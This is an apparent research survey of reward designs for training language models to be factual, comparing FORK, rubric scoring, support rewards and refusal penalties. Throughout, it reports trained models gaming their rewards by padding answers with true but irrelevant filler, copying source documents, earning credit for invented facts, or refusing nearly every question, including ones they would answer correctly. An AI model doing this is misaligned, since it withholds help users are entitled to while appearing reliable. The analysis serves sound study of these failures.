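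When β is 1, this is the same kind of average as F1@K, except that coverage comes from the rubric rather than a target number of claims. A higher β gives coverage more weight.

Suppose one answer has coverage of 0.6 and precision of 0.5, while a longer one has coverage of 0.7 and precision of 0.3. An ordinary rubric ranks the longer answer higher. With β set to 1, FORK gives the shorter answer 0.55 and the longer one 0.42, reversing the ranking.

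A simple average would also give the shorter answer a higher score here, but it lets a model offset poor coverage with high precision. When Ryu and colleagues trained with a simple average, precision rose to 55.3% and coverage fell to 26.2%. With FORK and a β of 1.25, precision was 49.0% and coverage was about the same as with the standard rubric, at 35.8%.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a similar combination but starts with the factuality check. It rewards claims that the evidence supports, then adds a question-specific rubric for coverage, because checking claims doesn't detect what an answer leaves out.

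### Why sentences worked better than general lines

The two general lines and the two questions about every sentence both cover truth and necessity, but precision rose from 27.6% with the general lines to 47.7% with the questions, and the win rate rose from 4.3% to 44.0%. When each sentence is judged, an answer with ten errors can score lower than an answer with one. But the researchers also gave the verdicts more weight, from two criteria in a long list to half of the final formula, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging each sentence. A developer could easily test this by giving the general lines half the total weight.

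The sentence questions and FORK differ mainly in how they decide what is necessary. To test FORK's method, Ryu and colleagues took 723 sentences from 40 answers and removed those FORK had labelled unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until they had removed 40% of all the sentences. When they instead asked the judge directly which sentences were necessary and removed the rest, coverage fell gradually from the start.

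More specific rules did not help. In two other runs, a language model wrote rules for each question, listing what a sentence should avoid, such as explaining the types of stroke to someone who had asked what to do while waiting for an ambulance. When the judge applied these rules alongside a check for correctness, win rates were 20.7% and 14.3%, compared with 44.0% for the two generic questions. Farrow and colleagues had found that question-specific criteria worked well when the criteria stated medical facts, but these rules mostly concerned padding and repetition.

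In science, FORK with a β of 1.25 raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% compared with the standard rubric, and coverage fell by only one percentage point. On ResearchQA, a separate set of scholarly questions, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

### An invented fact can still earn coverage

FORK lowers precision for a false sentence but keeps the coverage the sentence earned. Suppose the rubric for the sticking drawer gives equal weight to explaining the cause, suggesting a remedy, and saying which wax did best in tests. Two answers each explain the cause in one sentence and suggest a candle in another. The honest answer ends with "I don't know of any tests," and the other ends with the Ashdown workshop's results.

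| Answer | Coverage | Precision | FORK reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Invented test, judge notices | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.80 |
| Invented test, judge does not notice | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

If the judge credits the wax criterion, the invention earns the higher reward even when the judge recognises it as false. The honest sentence about tests meets no criterion, so FORK counts it as unnecessary. A false sentence can also raise the reward of a longer answer. Suppose an answer has 18 sentences, half of them correct and necessary, and meets a third of 26 equally weighted criteria. Its reward is 0.40. Adding a false sentence that the judge catches lowers the reward to 0.39 if the sentence meets no criterion, but raises it to 0.42 if it meets one.

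*MetaRubric* offers a way to close this gap. It scores each criterion for satisfaction, coverage and support, and counts only the lowest of the three as credit. If the judge recognised that a test was invented, the answer would therefore get no credit for the wax criterion. The rubric total also can't exceed the support score for the whole answer, so if the judge rated the Ashdown answer's support at 0.5, its total could be at most 0.5, however many criteria it met.

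The rule also addresses credit for missing content. *MetaRubric* tested this problem by deleting from 1,000 answers the information or action that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. Training with the full method raised scores on a difficult version of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points over the comparison methods. The method also revises the criteria and their weights during training, so the limits on credit may explain only part of that gain.

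### Did the answers become more accurate?

Ryu and colleagues' precision figures can't be used to answer this, because they count a sentence only if it is both true and necessary. In the sample of 40 answers from the untrained model, FORK labelled 51% of the sentences unnecessary, so precision could not have exceeded 49% even if every sentence had been true. A model could raise its precision a great deal by cutting unnecessary sentences without correcting any errors.

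The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate factual correctness separately, with the same seven-point scale that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

| Model | Factual correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.90 | 4.83 | 5.58 | 4.94 |
| Standard rubric | 3.77 | 5.34 | 1.14 | 3.29 |
| Two general lines added | 3.76 | 5.64 | 1.85 | 3.79 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 4.81 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 5.20 |

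FORK prevented nearly all of the decline that standard training caused, but it did not make answers more accurate than before training. However, its answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's, and the scale depends on the number of errors, so there may have been fewer errors per sentence. The researchers don't report this rating for the models trained with the sentence questions or with the overall comparison.

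Cutting unnecessary sentences can also remove errors. One problem was to calculate the work done by a force on a particle that travels once around a circle. The model trained with the standard rubric correctly calculated 2π, then added a verification step with the false claim that the force was conservative, which would make the work zero. GPT-5.4 labelled the whole step unnecessary. The FORK model ended its response after giving 2π.

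The judge labeled claims for correctness from its own knowledge, without a search. Ryu and colleagues told it to mark any claim it couldn't confirm as uncertain, giving niche studies, named sources and very specific figures as examples. This sensibly guards against a test like the Ashdown workshop's, but it also means the judge should mark real studies as uncertain when it can't confirm them. The judge's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority verdict of three frontier models, compared with 0.35 for the weakest judge they considered. As with panels of judges, agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

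In the correctness step, the judge could use search instead of its memory, without any change to the rest of FORK. At 18 sentences per answer, one pass through the medical training questions would require about 3.6 million checks, so a developer might use search only to check sentences that name a source or give a figure.

### An overall comparison

The last option is to have a judge compare two answers. In Ryu and colleagues' version, the judge receives the rubric, the new answer and one from the untrained model. It rates both answers for coverage, correctness and necessity, then picks a winner. The reward is 1 if the new answer wins, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if it loses.

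This produced a win rate of 65.4%, close to FORK's 68.0%, but much lower coverage. The reward measured whether an answer was preferred to the untrained model's, as the win rate does, so a high win rate was expected. The reward also didn't depend on how much better the answer was. Once every new answer beats the untrained model's, they all get the same score, so training can't improve them further.

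The win rates also depend on the instructions given to GPT-5.4. With a different prompt, the overall comparison won 80.8% of the time, the two sentence questions 84.6% and FORK 84.8%. FORK's lead over the sentence questions, which was large in the main results, shrank to 0.2 percentage points, so the sentence questions are a reasonable first choice because they are simpler.

A judge that compares answers needs instructions for weighing factual accuracy against other qualities. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write these instructions from examples. For each subject area, the model used 100 comparisons with known winners to write several sets of instructions, then kept the set that worked best. The instructions for factual questions state that "factual accuracy is the gatekeeper". An answer with any invented detail loses to one without, whatever its length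 or style, and clarity is used only to break ties.

The researchers tested these instructions on sets of four answers, where the judge had to find the best one.

| Judge | No added guidance | Its own rubric for each question | Learned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 45.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 65.0% | 84.4% |

Writing a new rubric for every question made both judges worse at finding the factual answer. The rubric writer was given only the question, so its rubrics often left out the detail that distinguished the answers. The learned instructions were more useful even though they were the same for every factual question.

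The instructions were less useful on other tasks. On ordinary chat, those written for factual questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from about 94% to 86%. On pairs of medical answers from HealthBench, instructions learned for that test raised its accuracy only from 53.5% to 54.3%, which Yue and colleagues attribute partly to the knowledge the task requires. The researchers did not use the instructions as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a model trained that way would invent fewer facts.

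## What goes wrong when factuality itself is rewarded?

A model can raise its factuality score without becoming more reliable. It can leave out anything uncertain, add true statements that nobody asked for, or decline to answer. Researchers have seen all three in training, mostly with small open models, and which one appears depends largely on small details of the reward.

### Saying less

*From Refuse to Richness* trained Qwen3-4B with rewards that differed only in what they scored. One gave 1 if an AI judge found every factual sentence in the answer supported, and 0 otherwise. Another scored only how well the answer covered a question-specific rubric of required and optional points. The required points were worth up to 0.8, and the optional ones counted only if the answer covered all the required ones. A third reward mixed the two.

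The table gives averages over four tests, then the results for one of them, FACTS Grounding, in which every question comes with a document.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, all tests | Coverage, all tests | Fully supported, FACTS Grounding | Coverage, FACTS Grounding | Factual sentences, FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
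| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 49.9% | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by more than a quarter. Fewer than one in ten answers were fully supported when only coverage was rewarded.

The averages exaggerate how much the support reward reduced coverage. About 70% of the drop comes from a test that asked for biographies without giving the model a document. Coverage on that test fell below 5% with every reward, even the one that rewarded only coverage. The drop on FACTS Grounding is clearer evidence, and there the model also wrote half as many factual sentences.

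Shorter answers are more likely to be fully supported. If 44% of answers with 9.5 factual sentences are fully supported, and errors are independent, each sentence has about a 92% chance of being supported. An answer with 4.6 factual sentences would then have a 67% chance of being fully supported. The trained model reached 81%, so brevity alone could explain more than half of its gain over 44%.

The same calculation makes the other rewards look better. Unsupported sentences fall from about 8% of the total to 3–5% with all three rewards, including the one for coverage alone, whose answers rarely passed because they were so long. These figures are rough because errors probably cluster in some answers.

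In early runs with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the support reward made answers shrink sharply within a few training steps. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The penalty rules out the most extreme shortening but gives the model no reason to include more than the minimum.

The support reward also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with facts. In creative writing, Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with the support reward, but rose to 29.2% with the mixed reward.

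### Hard gates and soft terms

A *hard gate* cancels the whole reward if an answer fails the factuality check, however much it covers. The veto in *V-Rubrics* works this way. A *soft term* gives factuality a share of the reward and leaves the rest intact. The mixed reward in *From Refuse to Richness* uses a soft term:

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

The support score is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise. The preference score is 1 if a judge told not to focus on factuality prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer.

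Suppose two answers each contain one unsupported sentence, but one covers 80% of the rubric and the other 10%. A hard gate gives both 0, so training can't favour the more thorough one. The mixed reward, ignoring preference, gives them 0.32 and 0.04. Most of the untrained model's answers contained an unsupported sentence, so under a hard gate it would have learned nothing about coverage from them.

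According to the paper, multiplying coverage by support hurt performance on tasks outside training, but its results tables don't include that version of the reward. The evidence against hard gates therefore comes mainly from the reward for support alone, which didn't reward coverage at all.

The soft term deters a first invented fact well. If a rubric has eight required points, covering one more adds 0.04 to the reward, while losing the support term subtracts 0.5. Inventing a fact to cover that point therefore lowers the average reward as long as the judge catches more than 8% of inventions. But as with any yes-or-no accuracy criterion, further inventions don't lower the reward once support is 0. Support was 0 for about 73% of the trained model's answers. Under FORK, each further false sentence still lowers precision.

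### True but irrelevant filler

Paying for more supported claims seems an obvious way to stop a model from saying too little. Chen and colleagues at Meta, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined precision with a bonus for detail and a check on relevance:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × preference

As in the precision formula, T is the total number of claims and S is the number supported. Preference is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance counts. In the main experiment, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1.

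Even with λ at 0, answers with more claims get a higher reward at the same precision. For an answer with precision P and T claims, the first part of the reward is P × T ÷ (T + 1), which grows with T. At a precision of 0.75, an answer with 4 claims gets 0.60, one with 12 gets 0.69 and one with 40 gets 0.73. The 1 is only there to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims.

This reward discourages guessing. Adding a claim to the 12-claim answer raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 69% chance of being labelled supported, compared with 28% under F1@20. But a true claim always raises the reward, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Ten true but irrelevant claims would raise the first part of the reward by 0.13, from 0.69 to 0.83, which is more than the 0.1 the answer could lose for being less relevant.

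In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

They tested different versions of the reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer was more helpful than the original model's.

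| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

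The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It raised its precision and its number of supported claims by adding general statements that were correct but irrelevant. Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance check lowered precision by about six points and raised the win rate above 50%.

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here, although the support reward had shortened Qwen3-4B's. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, possibly because the formula slightly favours longer answers.

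Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward and found more examples of filler. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version responded that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93. Without that description, the answer would have contained no supported claims and that part would have been 0. This version had no relevance check, but adding one made no measurable difference in their experiment.

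The final model put irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. The highest was 46%. Reinforcement learning also barely changed the model's answers from the earlier supervised stage. The experiment therefore shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that it caused the model to write filler. The 36% figure may also be too high, because where two human reviewers agreed on whether a claim was relevant, they confirmed only 55% of the AI judge's "irrelevant" labels.

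A model that answers from supplied documents can also score well easily by copying them, because a copied sentence is almost certain to count as supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking and cites earlier research on AI search engines in which more precise citations went with more copying and lower perceived usefulness.

### Refusals and one-word answers

Whether "I don't know" pays depends on the rewards for right and wrong answers too. If a right answer earns r points, a refusal a points and a wrong answer w points, refusing has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is below

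(a − w) ÷ (r − w)

The table applies this formula to four published rewards. KnowRL is one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, and its row covers only the correctness part of its reward. Binary RAR comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The other two come from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

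| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Refusing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| *Honesty Is a Race*, break-even penalty | 1 | 0 | −2.34 | 70% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A small model that is right less than two-thirds of the time scores higher under KnowRL's reward by refusing every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model refused at least 96% of questions by the end. In a fifth run, which used both the preparatory training and the lower learning rate described in the KnowRL paper, the model refused only 0.2%.

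The released KnowRL model also refuses often. On 500 short factual questions, it declined to answer 93%, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure excludes questions it declined.

Training also changes the model's chance of being right, so the threshold alone doesn't predict the outcome. *Honesty Is a Race* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The model was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 2.34 points. When the penalty was four times that, the model stopped answering within 80 steps in both runs. It kept answering when the penalty was 1.25 times the break-even value, because its accuracy passed the required 75% within the first 40 steps.

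Penalizing errors can even make a model stop answering questions it would get right. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) tracked a group of questions that the model answered correctly about 95% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten steps of training with an error penalty, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell below 1% in all three runs. Once the model refuses on every attempt, all attempts earn the same reward, so nothing in training pushes it back towards answering.

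Developers disagree about how to score a refusal. *TruthRL* (2025) compared scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and found that 0 worked best. The penalty led to more hallucination, and the bonus led to too many refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate bonus reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. These findings may be compatible, since the effect of a bonus depends on how correct and wrong answers are scored.

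FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, produced very short answers instead of refusals. Training cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Precision was the highest of any method, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but each biography contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims. The answers had already shrunk during supervised training on short reference answers, before the reward was used, so the training data are a more likely cause than the reward.

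### One success and five disappointing reproductions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a large fall in hallucination without most of these side effects. During training, a language model checks each whole answer against passages from web pages collected in advance. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with this reward and two alternatives. AlpacaEval is a general test in which an AI judge compares answers.

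| Reward | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, average of two tests | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 80.4% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Rewarding an AI judge's overall rating made the biographies less accurate, while the AlpacaEval score stayed about the same. With Binary RAR, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average score on ten general tests, including mathematics and coding, rose slightly from 61.6 to 62.2.

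The reward alone can't explain this restraint, since a refusal always earns the maximum score. Training also included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem. They also stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. A developer who copied only the reward might get a model that says very little.

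Checking for contradictions can also miss some fabricated facts. No web page mentions the Ashdown workshop's test of beeswax, so none contradicts it, and an answer that cites the test could still earn a reward of 1. However, the final evaluation did count unsupported claims as errors, and those fell a great deal, so the model may have learned to leave out uncertain details in general. The paper doesn't report separately on invented sources.

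The VeriScore result shouldn't count heavily against the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The description of the VeriScore baseline includes no relevance check, and the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward also lowered the win rate of the model trained with it when it lacked that check.

Amatya and colleagues found much less encouraging results for five other methods, including KnowRL, FAITH and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested it on biographies, general requests and two sets of short questions. No method significantly improved the model overall. Apart from FAITH's very short biographies, the only significant gain was 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies, for the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, after irrelevant claims had been removed. That gain disappeared with F1@23. On TruthfulQA,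 accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with that reward and to 17.0% with FAITH.

The researchers did not test Binary RAR, so their results neither confirm nor contradict it. They also couldn't match the original amount of training. For the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they ran 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their reproduction of the original set-up, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, against 21 in the published work. They trained each method only once for the shared comparison, so the variation between runs is unknown. The comparison is good evidence that these methods don't give dependable gains on a new model with little training, but it doesn't show what they achieve with full training.

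Some of their tests followed the original work more closely. They retrained the 70-billion-parameter model from *FLAME*, but had to replace the reward models, which were unreleased. Factuality improved, as *FLAME* reported, but the model won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons against a conventionally trained version, compared with the reported 51.2%. The released model for another method, FactAlign, made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from.

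Preference training can also prioritize factuality. Chaduvula and colleagues modified DPO by swapping the preference labels on any pair in which the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, and by giving extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 8.4% after this training, compared with 30.2% after ordinary DPO, with a modest loss of helpfulness. Rates fell in six of the seven models and rose slightly in the seventh, Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so the models may have learned partly to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as factual.

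### Measuring what an answer leaves out

A developer who tracks only false claims won't notice when a model starts saying too little. Counting supported claims doesn't solve this, because filler raises the count too. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a test that measures whether an answer contains what the question calls for. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One example is what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question has its own rubric of about 15 checks, which people revised and matched to web sources.

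Many questions have more good answers than one reply can include. For a question about which dishes use an ingredient, the rubric might require at least two from a list of seven and give extra credit for more. The score doesn't depend on which of the seven the answer names.

The judge gives each check 1 point if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 if it leaves it out and −2 if it contradicts it. The score is the total points divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. An answer that meets six of ten equally important checks and leaves out the rest scores 0.60. Filling one gap correctly raises the score to 0.70, while filling it with something false lowers it to 0.36. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has more than about a 70% chance of being right, assuming the judge would notice a contradiction.

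Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Its answers contradicted 4.1% of the checks and omitted the content required by 29.2%. Part of the difficulty was identifying the object in the photograph. The model's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object.

Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted only 2.6% of the checks, but it left out 38.6% and scored 53.1%. A measure that counted only errors would have ranked it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it also drafted the questions and rubrics. A Claude judge gave the same ranking, but the rubrics could still be biased.

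Like other question-specific rubrics, GAMUT's would miss most invented studies, so the test can't replace a check on individual claims.
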